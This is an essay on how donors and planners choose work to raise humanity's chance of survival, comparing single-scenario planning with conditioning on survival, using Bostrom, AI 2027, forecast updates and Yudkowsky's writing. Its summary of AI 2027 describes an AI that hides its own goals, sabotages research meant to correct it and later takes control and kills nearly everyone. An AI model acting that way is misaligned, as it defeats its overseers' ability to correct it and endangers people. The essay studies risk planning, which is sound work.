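# Choosing What to Work On for Humanity's Survival: Fixing a Scenario or Conditioning on Survival

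## The choice to be made, and the terms it needs

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent loss of nearly all the value the future could have had. Philosophers, forecasters and charitable funders have spent more than two decades on how to make one less likely, and much of the difficulty is deciding what to prepare for. A donor with a fixed budget may want to raise the chance of survival, meaning that humanity avoids existential catastrophe over some period, such as the rest of this century, without knowing how hard survival will be. Suppose the donor can afford either a stockpile of respirators or a campaign to stop anyone from building pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but not both. If engineered pandemics turn out fairly easy to contain, the stockpile may be the one thing missing. If they turn out very hard to contain, the stockpile will achieve little,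 and the money would have done more in the campaign.

One way to decide is to fix a scenario, a description of how the coming years go that is specific enough to plan around. The donor writes one down, usually the most likely, and treats it as given. They then list possible interventions (projects or policies) and fund whichever does best in that scenario. This gives definite answers, but they can depend heavily on the scenario. *The first type of transformative AI?*, from the research organisation Forethought, compares two paths to AI that matches people across the board. On one, AI research speeds itself up before much else changes, the new systems arrive among institutions like today's, and preparing to automate safety research looks especially important. On the other, AI transforms the economy first, and it is a much bigger political issue by the time anyone can build such systems. The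 chosen scenario may also not happen. Five independent details, each 80% likely, give a scenario a probability of about 33%, and it may still be the most likely on the list. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so the planner still has to judge which group of scenarios is more likely.

The other way is to condition on survival. The donor supposes that humanity survived, asks what the world is then probably like and what brought survival about, and spends the money on making those causes more likely. The donor therefore studies the surviving worlds, which are the possible futures in which humanity survives, weighted by how probable each is given survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, reason this way about AI. They start from an argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and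 that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Then they sort the most likely "survival stories", each a way the future could go if humanity survived instead. A reply to them, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), points out that this order is unusual, because debates about AI risk normally start from humanity's continued existence and ask how probable a disaster is, whereas Cappelen and colleagues start from the disaster and look for what could avert it.

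A scenario can be a recommendation rather than a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, became famous for a prediction called AI 2027. Its later Plan A starts on a similar timeline, but *Introducing Plan A* presents it as a road map showing the best course of action the group could devise and what would happen if America took it. A donor who plans within such a scenario is planning for a future the group recommends, which may be very different from the one it expects.

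### Why survival became the target

A donor who cares about how well the future goes could aim at many things besides survival, such as faster growth or better government. The case for singling out survival depends on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a project with a one-in-ten chance of preventing 50 deaths, and otherwise no effect, prevents 5 deaths in expectation.

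The classic argument, from the philosopher Bostrom (2003), begins with an apparent case for haste. Suppose a technologically mature civilisation could settle the Virgo Supercluster, which has roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars, and ten billion people could live around each. Every second of delay then loses more than ten trillion potential human lives. If those lives would be worth living, bringing settlement forward by even a second seems to do more good than almost anything else.

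Bostrom concludes, however, that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and anything people do now will shift the date of settlement by years or decades at most, so speed gains only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas never settling them loses all of it. By his reckoning, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because one percent of even a billion years is 10 million. For someone who wants to maximise expected total welfare, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" therefore simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" He later recast the maxim as a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This amounts to maximising the probability of survival.

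Such a rule is appealing for practical reasons. In the talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (2014), Bostrom compared the problem to chess. No player can calculate every line to the end of the game, so a chess program looks some moves ahead and scores the resulting position on rough measures like material and king safety. The probability of survival is a similar score for the long-run future. It is far easier to reason about than the total value of everything that will ever happen, but it can mislead when the assumptions behind it fail.

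Some of those assumptions are moral. Bostrom's 2003 argument assumes that additional good lives add value, and that this value is discounted little or not at all if they are far in the future. On a "person-affecting" view, which is concerned with people who exist now or will come to exist, the lives that never begin are no longer a reason why extinction is bad. If nobody alive today will see the settled cosmos, sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years of life from each of about six billion people (the population when Bostrom wrote). That would be a huge disaster, but of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease, so reducing the risk becomes one very important cause among several. But some people alive today might live long enough to benefit, and Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. That possibility makes speed matter too, because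 they could die of old age first if progress is slow and careful.

The rest of the approximation concerns how much the future could be worth. The key premise, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) calls Dichotomy, is that the future will almost certainly be worth either close to nothing or close to some very high amount, and that no action can make it worth something in between. The case for Maxipok also needs two milder premises, that people can shift probability from the bad outcomes to the good ones, and that differences within each group are small compared with the gap between the groups. If all this holds, raising the chance of survival is nearly the only thing that matters.

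Forethought's counterexample to Maxipok is a world where small terrorist groups could kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, permanently making the future 5% less valuable. The expected value is 0.99 of a full-value future without the government and 0.95 with it, but someone following Maxipok would still set up the government.

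Bostrom defends the premise by suggesting that many sufficiently good civilisations might, given time, converge on something near the best. The same Forethought paper counters with the example of a permanent dictator, whose society could end up anywhere from terrible to excellent depending on what the dictator wants. This seems a fair reply to anyone who thinks convergence is nearly certain, though it doesn't show how often such cases arise. Bostrom also said in the 2014 talk that Maxipok would not always give the right answer. If there were a serious risk of a hellish future much worse than extinction, it might be right to accept slightly more existential risk to make that future less likely.

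So the maxim is safest for interventions that mainly change whether humanity survives, and weaker for those that also change what the survivors inherit. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely (I)* points out that even if the future is hugely valuable if humanity survives and nearly worthless if it does not, it does not follow that an intervention's value depends only on how much it raises the chance of survival, because interventions can also differ in how good they make the futures in which humanity survives. The essay adds that someone who assumed this anyway would not go badly wrong. A related objection is that the worlds a donor manages to save may be worse than the average surviving world, which changes the calculation again.

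### Two uses of "conditional on survival"

The probability of one thing conditional on another is its probability once the other is taken as true. Imagine 100 equally likely futures. A strong treaty on dangerous research exists in 40 of them, humanity survives in 50, and both happen in 30. The probability of survival given the treaty is then 30/40, or 0.75, while the probability of the treaty given survival is 30/50, or 0.60. The two are easy to confuse, and planners who begin from survival are using the second.

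Conditioning on survival also changes beliefs that seem unrelated to it. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely (I)* gives the example of someone unsure whether animals matter morally as much as humans and whether machines can become as intelligent as humans. Both questions depend partly on whether humans are special. Survival is more likely if such machines are impossible, so supposing survival makes it more likely that humans are special, and therefore less likely that animals matter equally. With the essay's illustrative numbers, the probability that animals matter equally falls from 59% to 34%.

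Writers use the phrase "conditional on survival" for two different projects, and a simple formula separates them. If a future without survival is worth about zero, then

expected value of the future ≈ P(survival) × expected value given survival.

The planning method described here conditions on survival to raise the first factor, the probability of survival, by looking at surviving worlds for clues about what made survival likelier. The other project takes survival as given and tries to raise the second factor, which MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, calls Flourishing. In his illustration, humanity has a 0.8 probability of surviving and, if it does, achieves only a tenth of the value of the best feasible futures, for an expected value of 0.08. Eliminating the risk to survival would add 0.02, while raising surviving futures to the best feasible level would add 0.72, 36 times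 as much. The ratio compares the sizes of the two problems but does not measure how much a given sum of money would do about either. MacAskill regards doubts about tractability as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority.

The same surviving world can matter to both projects for different reasons. Suppose survival is very unlikely, so most worlds where humanity survives are strange. In one, terrorists attacked the datacentres and halted AI development. In another, civilisation collapsed and most human knowledge was lost. Someone trying to make survival more likely has to ask whether people survived because development halted, and whether there is an acceptable way to halt it. If the aim is instead to improve the future given survival, they have to find work that would still do some good after the attacks or the collapse.

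For the formula to work, "survival" has to exclude every future worth about zero, and authors define it differently. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) counts this century as survived if nothing by 2100 has almost guaranteed a future of near-zero value. Near-zero means within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where 100% is the value of a future at the 99.99th centile of one's expectations. By that test, there might still be a fair chance of "survival" after a pandemic killed every human, because another species could evolve and build a civilisation. In this report, human extinction always counts as failure. Cappelen and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether AI destroys humanity.

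### Three kinds of world

A single figure for the chance of survival leaves out how much the outcome can still be changed, which the donor needs to know. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) illustrates this with a campaign for a bill in a city council. In one case, the members are undecided and the bill has about even odds. In the other, the mayor has probably made up their mind and most members will follow, but the campaigner doesn't know which way, so the odds again look even. Lobbying the members seems much more worthwhile in the first case.

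Log-odds help to quantify this. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 when p is 0.5, positive above that and negative below. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to about 0.73, a gain of 23 percentage points, while it raises 0.01 to about 0.027, a gain of less than 2 points. If a unit of effort always moves the log-odds by the same amount, it changes an outcome's probability most when that probability is near 0.5. But Forethought warns that the amount varies enormously from one problem to another.

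To compare the methods, suppose the donor thinks the world is one of three kinds. In an easy world, humanity will probably survive without the donor's help. In a middling world, either outcome is plausible, and in a hard world, humanity almost certainly won't survive. The default chance of survival is how likely humanity is to survive if the donor does nothing.

| Kind of world | Probability that the world is of this kind | Default chance of survival | Product |
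| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Hard | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Overall | 1.00 | | 0.41 |

The figures are invented. Together they give an overall chance of survival of 0.41, which is lower than MacAskill's estimate for this century (above 0.80) and much higher than the 1% that *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely (I)* uses to illustrate a pessimist's view. The overall chance is nearly the same as the default chance in a middling world, so a donor who knew only that number might well picture a middling world, although the probability of being in one is just 0.30.

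The donor can spend the budget on a tailored programme, which helps in one kind of world and does nothing in the other two, or on a general programme, which helps somewhat in all three. The donor has to choose before finding out which kind of world this is.

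## Fixing a scenario and planning inside it

Fixing a scenario takes five steps. The donor from the earlier example, who must choose between a stockpile of respirators and a campaign against dangerous pathogens, could follow them like this:

1. Choose the scenario. The donor settles on one course of events, say a laboratory-made virus that spreads fast but that good masks can stop.
2. Write it out in order, with dates, people and their motives, asking at each stage what would happen next.
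3. Find the decision points, where someone could act differently and change the outcome. In the second week of the outbreak, a health ministry might hand its masks to hospital staff or keep them back.
4. Compare the actions available at each point, including any that have to start years earlier. The ministry can hand out masks only if somebody has already paid for them.
5. List the signs that would show the scenario is wrong, and decide in advance what to do if they appear. If tests showed that new strains got past ordinary respirators, the donor would stop buying them.

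Much depends on which scenario the donor picks, and planners have picked theirs in quite different ways.

### From Shell to nearcasting

Scenario planning at the oil company Shell grew out of distrust of forecasts. Pierre Wack, who led the work there for part of the 1970s, wrote in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) that planning on forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that since the early 1970s the errors had become more frequent and sometimes enormous. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), he and his colleague Ted Newland told plausible stories about how the business world around Shell might develop, and prediction was never really the purpose. Shell (2013) credits these stories with preparing its executives for the oil crisis, because they had already imagined one. But a company's account of its own foresight is weak evidence, since a fair test would also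 count the imagined crises that never happened.

Scenario planners normally work with several futures at once. According to *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, all such methods evaluate each strategy across a range of plausible scenarios. For *AI Scenarios 2030*, the Government Office for Science combined six critical uncertainties into five contrasting stories. It left out any new action by the UK government so that officials could test policies against the stories.

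Someone who fixes a single scenario still tells a story about the future but no longer compares it with others. One reason to fix a single scenario is that managers struggle to act on a large set. In a companion article, Wack recalled telling a well-known futurist that his six scenarios were beautifully written but "impenetrable", and that managers wouldn't know what to do with them. The magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that write scenarios find it hard to base decisions on them.

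In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a method for choosing a single AI scenario and called it nearcasting. The name comes from "nowcasting", where analysts estimate who would win an election held today. A nearcaster assumes that transformative AI, which would speed up science and technology enough to bring about a deeply unfamiliar future, arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. In his own nearcast, Karnofsky imagines a company, Magma, that has good reason to think it could build such a system within about a year. Magma can delay the system for 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor overtaking it, and Karnofsky asks how it should use that time.

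Karnofsky's assumptions imply a very abrupt jump from ordinary life to a transformed world, though he expected the change to be more gradual. He chose the scenario partly because it is easier to think about, and planners can ask afterwards how the real future might differ. He also argued that if transformative AI does come soon, people will have little time to react, which makes thinking done beforehand more valuable. This second reason is about how much preparation can achieve in a scenario, so it could justify choosing one that isn't the most likely.

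### Why the authors of AI 2027 wrote one story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is much more concrete. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, increasingly automates its own programming, and China steals its leading model. During 2027, AI research speeds up until the systems are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Meanwhile, staff find signs that the AI has goals of its own and may be sabotaging the research meant to correct it. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to continue or slow down, with a Chinese competitor only a few months behind.

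That vote is the main decision point, and the story has an ending for each result. If the committee votes to continue, AI systems gradually take control of the economy and kill nearly everyone in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and humanity survives.

The authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They chose a single concrete story because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". Working out the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed. Definite predictions would also let others judge years later who had been right.

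Eli Lifland, one of the authors, described the drawback of this choice on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Vague statements are more likely to be true, so the team tried to be as plausible as it could at the level of detail it wanted. On the most important questions, such as whether the AI would have its own goals, they wrote what they thought most likely. But they also had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For example, the story gives the AI one specific set of goals, which Lifland recalled they had given a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

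They also couldn't just choose the most likely event at every step, because the story would then be too calm. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it most likely won't happen in any given month, but there is about a 52% chance of at least one such event over two years. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably still had too few strange events.

The authors added the second ending later to show what success might look like. Lifland said they also worried that a single ending would make them seem too certain. For a while they tried to write a more robust version, in which humanity survives even if a pause of two or three months is too short to make the AI safe. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because it needed too much cooperation between rival countries. So a donor who plans inside the hopeful ending is assuming that the technical problem can be solved within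 a few months.

### How the dates moved

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction, and Lifland told AXRP that they focused on the year more than the team had expected. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for advanced AI to arrive (their mode), but the dates by which they gave it even odds (their medians) were later. A median can be later than the mode here because advanced AI could be delayed by decades but could not arrive much before the present. Anyone who took the title as the date to plan for was therefore planning for an arrival by the end of 2027, to which the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave less than even odds.

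The forecasts have changed considerably since. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists medians up to January 2026 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers a lower milestone, the automated coder, reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much bigger change on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which turned to the superhuman AI researcher. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the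 world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Medians: Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
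| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the update's authors think it will likely arrive in 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI | The authors give a 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. The biggest reason for the change was a report from METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

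Earlier, progress had looked slower than the scenario predicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's figures with events and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. For instance, the scenario predicted a score of 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best real system scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. Then in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

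These checks were possible only because the scenario contained numbers that could turn out wrong, which is an advantage over vaguer predictions. But a donor also has to decide what to do when the signs conflict or change direction within a year. Someone who planned in January around Kokotajlo's median would have been preparing for AGI at the end of 2030, but by November would have had good reason to think it might come three years sooner. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that would leave, or if it needs the crucial events to happen in 2027 and has no fallback.

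### Judging an action inside a model

A planner with a numerical model of the future can use it to compare particular actions. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.) The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in his group's modelling the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thought this estimate was slightly too low. Research and development will continue during the six weeks, which presumably explains most of the difference between the length of the delay and its effect.

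Lifland compared this with a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. Amodei had committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day waiting period. If the company kept to it for as long as AI was speeding up AI research, the waiting period would delay full automation of that research by a median of about 2 weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The waiting period's effect differs from that of the training delay partly because the waiting period would apply repeatedly, while the training delay happens once.

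This answer is much clearer than those in most discussions of AI policy, but it measures only the delay. To estimate the change in the chance of survival, the donor also needs to estimate what people would do with the extra time. Lifland believes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, in which case 2 or 3 days hardly matter. Someone who expected Anthropic to use the six weeks to fix a serious safety problem, or expected competitors to follow its example, would value the decision more, for reasons unrelated to the 2 or 3 days. Because the November evidence was so far from what the group's model predicted, the exact number of days is also less trustworthy than the finding that a repeated waiting period causes more delay than a single late start.

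### When one scenario gives the right answer

The right overall choice depends on every scenario, weighted by its probability. Suppose that the donor lists n scenarios, exactly one of which will turn out to be true, and that scenario i has probability p<sub>i</sub>. Let v<sub>i</sub>(a) be the value of taking action a if scenario i is true. Then

expected value of a = p<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub>(a) + p<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub>(a) + … + p<sub>n</sub>v<sub>n</sub>(a).

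For a donor who cares only about survival, v<sub>i</sub>(a) is simply the chance of survival in scenario i after action a.

To compare a with an alternative b, write d<sub>i</sub> for v<sub>i</sub>(a) − v<sub>i</sub>(b), which is how much better a does in scenario i. The overall advantage of a is then

D = p<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + p<sub>n</sub>d<sub>n</sub>.

A donor who has fixed scenario k looks only at d<sub>k</sub> and prefers a if d<sub>k</sub> is positive. This gives the right answer whenever D has the same sign as d<sub>k</sub>, which the donor can count on in three situations.

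The simplest case is when the same action ranks first in every scenario. All the terms then have the same sign, so their sum does too, and the donor would choose the same action whichever scenario they fixed.

It also works if the choice makes no difference in the other scenarios. Their terms are then zero, so D = p<sub>k</sub>d<sub>k</sub>, which has the same sign as d<sub>k</sub> however small p<sub>k</sub> is. For example, someone choosing between two smoke alarms that cost the same can plan for a fire, even though a fire is unlikely, because both alarms are equally useless if there is no fire.

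Finally, the donor's effort may change the chance of survival much more in the chosen scenario than elsewhere. More exactly, p<sub>k</sub>d<sub>k</sub> must be larger in magnitude than the sum of all the terms of opposite sign. This condition depends on both the scenario's probability and how much the choice matters in it, so choosing the most probable scenario accounts for only the first.

The formula works only if the probabilities don't depend on what the donor does. A donor who might sway the committee's vote in AI 2027 can't treat the two endings as scenarios with fixed probabilities, because the donation could change those probabilities. The scenarios should differ only in things the donor can't influence, such as how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. The donation's effect on the vote then belongs in v<sub>i</sub>.

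In the running example the scenarios are the three kinds of world. A donor who goes by probability alone will pick the hard world, the likeliest of the three. Suppose the programme tailored to hard worlds raises the chance of survival there by 3 percentage points, while the general programme raises it by 2 points in an easy world, 5 in a middling world and 1 in a hard one. (These figures are invented too.)

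| Kind of world | Probability | Gain from the programme tailored to hard worlds | Gain from the general programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 0.30 | 0 points | 2 points |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0 points | 5 points |
| Hard | 0.40 | 3 points | 1 point |
| Expected gain | | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |

The tailored programme looks three times as good as the general one in the hard world, but the general programme does about twice as much good over all three kinds of world. The tailored programme's advantage in the hard world adds 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 points to D, and its disadvantages in the other two subtract 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 5 = 2.1. With the easy and middling worlds still equally likely, the tailored programme would come out ahead only if the hard world's probability were above about 0.64.

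Another weakness of choosing the most likely scenario is that the answer depends on how the donor divides up the possibilities. Suppose the donor splits the hard world into one where the technical problem is too difficult and one where governments won't cooperate, each with a probability of 0.20. The easy and middling worlds are now the most likely, at 0.30 each, so the donor would plan for one of those, although nothing about the world has changed. The sum over scenarios avoids this problem because splitting a term in two doesn't change the total.

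### How detail changes judgements of probability

Writing out a scenario can distort the donor's probabilities, which we have so far taken as given. Adding details can never make a scenario more probable, but people often judge that it does. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when someone rates a combination of events as more probable than one of the events alone.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one of their studies, 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in July 1982 estimated the probability of events in 1983. One group estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Both groups gave low figures, but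 on average the estimates for the combination were more than three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody directly contradicted themselves. A donor who reads one detailed scenario is in the same position, with no plainer version to compare it with.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting political forecasts from experts, tested scenario exercises more directly in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had people judge the probabilities of different futures for Canada, including the secession of Quebec, and for Japan, and then work through detailed scenarios of how each might happen. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so their probabilities should have added up to 1. After the exercise they added up to more, because people had raised the probability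 of each future they imagined without lowering the rest enough. The effect was strongest in the experts he called foxes, who draw on many different ideas and were usually the better forecasters. It was weaker in hedgehogs, who explain most things by one big idea and found it easier to dismiss stories that didn't fit. If anything, the exercise made the foxes' forecasts less accurate.

A donor who writes out only one scenario would tend to overestimate its probability. In the running example, a donor who described the hard world in vivid detail, and then put its probability at 0.65 instead of 0.40, would switch to the tailored programme without having learned anything new. But neither study measured whether scenarios lead to better or worse plans, and a story could help someone find an action that works even if it gives them a wrong probability.

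### What writing a scenario exposes

The AI Futures Project makes roughly this defence in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which argues that many proposals turn out not to work as soon as somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. One example is the aim of beating China to AGI. The writer has to continue the story after the victory and decide what the winner does with a year's lead while China declares a national emergency and starts a race of its own. Another example is retraining workers who lose their jobs to automation. This may have worked in the past, but a writer who imagines AI doing all knowledge work has to say which jobs these workers will move into and how soon AI will be able to do those too.

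The group also found a gap in its own plan this way. In a draft of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause development before either reached a certain level of AI. The writers realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without ways for each country to check on the other, and that much of the technology for this did not exist yet. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed what they thought people should work on now. Someone making a general argument for a treaty could easily have overlooked the need for this technology, and the discovery would probably have been just as useful even if the group had got the treaty's probability slightly wrong.

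The AI Futures Project treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement, just as a construction firm must submit a blueprint and a costing with its bid but may still not deserve the contract. The group also acknowledges several drawbacks of writing scenarios. Readers can't tell from a story which parts its writers are confident about, or which details the conclusion depends on. Writers can become surer of their views while still confused about the parts they skipped, and people tend to rate easily imagined events as more likely. The group thinks the biggest risk may be anchoring too much on one scenario, since even a best guess may not be very likely. It therefore writes many scenarios with different starting points. It also wants policies that would work in many other plausible worlds, which is the aim of robust decision making.

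Planning inside a fixed scenario suits a complete strategy better than a small contribution to one. For example, making AI companies legally liable for harm does little to change the outcome of AI 2027, where the danger comes from a race between countries and from an AI with its own goals. But liability might help in a future where the main danger is people misusing AI and where courts survive long enough to make companies pay. For proposals like this, the AI Futures Project suggests imagining a scenario in which the policy does matter, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far it departs from the main one.

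## Assuming something unlikely because the plan needs it

A planner can safely imagine a scenario in which a policy would matter, as long as they then ask how likely that scenario is. People are most tempted to skip this step when the most likely scenario looks hopeless. Suppose the donor comes to believe that the next engineered virus will probably get past any ordinary respirator. In that case the stockpile is useless, and the donor fears that humanity will die out whatever they do. So they decide to assume that respirators will work, and keep adding to the stockpile.

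This reasoning is partly right, because money spent on a hopeless case achieves nothing. But the donor has forgotten the campaign to stop anyone building such viruses, which might have helped in the case they wrote off. And if they can assume respirators work just because the plan needs them to, they can assume almost anything else for the same reason.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued against this way of thinking in his 1 April 2022 post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He had concluded that humanity would almost certainly fail at alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, and that AI would then kill everyone. In the post, an imaginary questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, since everyone dies if it doesn't. Yudkowsky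 tells them not to, because someone who conditions on a false fact has "mentally stepped out of reality".

### Yudkowsky's alternative

The questioner then argues from expected utility that if all the value lies in worlds where the scheme works, people should bet on those worlds. Yudkowsky's main answer is that survival, if it happens, probably won't come about that way. He wrote that "the surviving worlds look like people who lived inside their awful reality" and kept trying to improve their chances until something turned out better than they expected. They could use this luck because they had the resources and still saw their situation clearly.

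Suppose 50 different things could each turn out unexpectedly well, independently and with a probability of 1%. The chance that at least one does is about 39%, but a planner who picks one in advance and whose plan depends on it has only a 1% chance. Yudkowsky would think even these odds too optimistic, because he expects more bad surprises than good ones.

He also has practical objections. In a field this untested, he thinks a scheme that seems certain to work might have a 50% chance of working, and one that seems 40% likely to work has essentially no chance. These figures are impressions, and he offers no data for them. He adds that desperate schemes usually do harm, partly by taking resources away from people working on the problem as it is.

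Yudkowsky wants people to raise the log-odds of survival from whatever they believe those to be, instead of assuming better luck. He counts in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Going from a one-in-a-million chance to two in a million is a gain of one bit, and about 20 bits would bring the chance to one half. He calls these gains "dignity", so that people can take pride in them even if humanity dies. The scale makes it easier to see that a two-bit project beats a one-bit project when both would leave the chance of survival at roughly 0%. But ranking projects by their effect on the overall log-odds gives the same order as ranking them by their effect on the overall chance of survival, because log-odds rise whenever the probability does.

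In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it would be a mistake either to give up or to pile up optimistic assumptions. It had worked mainly on technical research for years, but in 2023 policymakers and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than it had expected, so it moved most of its attention to policy and communications. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. MIRI called such efforts "very unlikely to save us" but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous projects later. An off switch could be useful after several kinds of surprise, such as an AI disaster that alarmed governments without killing everyone.

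*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* objects that the post's near-certainty of doom seems wrong and would be very damaging if people widely adopted it. How likely doom is affects which assumptions count as lucky. For someone who gives humanity a 41% chance of survival, as in the running example, a world where survival is fairly easy is an ordinary possibility. But the warning against choosing beliefs to suit a plan applies however likely doom is.

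### How assumptions compound

Yudkowsky also worries that people keep adding assumptions. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they say they are doomed anyway if it is true, so they assume it is false. The donor might first assume that respirators will stop the virus. A year later they might also assume that doctors will notice the outbreak early, then that factories will keep running, and finally that governments will share supplies.

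Suppose each of these assumptions has a 20% probability and they are independent. After the first assumption, the donor's plan covers 20% of the probability. After the second it covers 4%, after the third 0.8%, and after the fourth 0.16%, or 1 in 625. A plan that raised the chance of survival by 10 percentage points in that world would raise the overall chance by 0.016 points. A dull project that added 0.02 points in every scenario would do more.

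*Burdensome Details* advises forecasters who want to avoid the conjunction fallacy to be wary of the word "and". The donor may never see the word, because they made the four assumptions months apart and compared each new one only with the world they were already imagining. Yudkowsky says that if there were an expected-utility argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once. That is a rule of thumb, and someone who kept a list of their assumptions and the probability of each could be more exact.

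The list should also record how the assumptions are related. For instance, competent governments might make all four more likely. If the first still has a 20% chance of holding, but each of the others has a 60% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 4.3%. That is 27 times what it would be if the assumptions were independent, but still a small part of what could happen.

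### Play to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish accepted most of this but disliked the name. In his reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he says "dying with dignity" makes him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He also says the post wasn't just an April Fool's joke, because he had heard Yudkowsky say basically the same things on other days.

Ladish's alternative comes from Magic: The Gathering, a card game in which players draw from decks they have built. Eli Rose suggested the comparison to him. When a player is far behind, trying to limit the damage nearly always just means losing more slowly. Good players instead look for their "outs", the lucky draws of their own or unlucky draws by their opponent that would still let them win, and play as though one of these will happen, however unlikely it is. If only one of the 40 cards left in the deck would save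 them and they have one more draw, they should set up the board for that card, because playing safe would give up their only chance of winning, which is 2.5%.

That sounds much like the reasoning Yudkowsky had condemned, so Ladish draws a distinction. He tells people not to condition on "comfortable improbabilities", but thinks they may work on "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to pick one and start on it, even if the others will probably never come together. In the donor's case, perhaps no response to a pandemic can succeed unless someone notices the outbreak in time. If so, someone working on treatments may assume that the outbreak will be noticed. Assuming that respirators will work is different if humanity could also survive by preventing the outbreak, because survival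 would not then depend on respirators.

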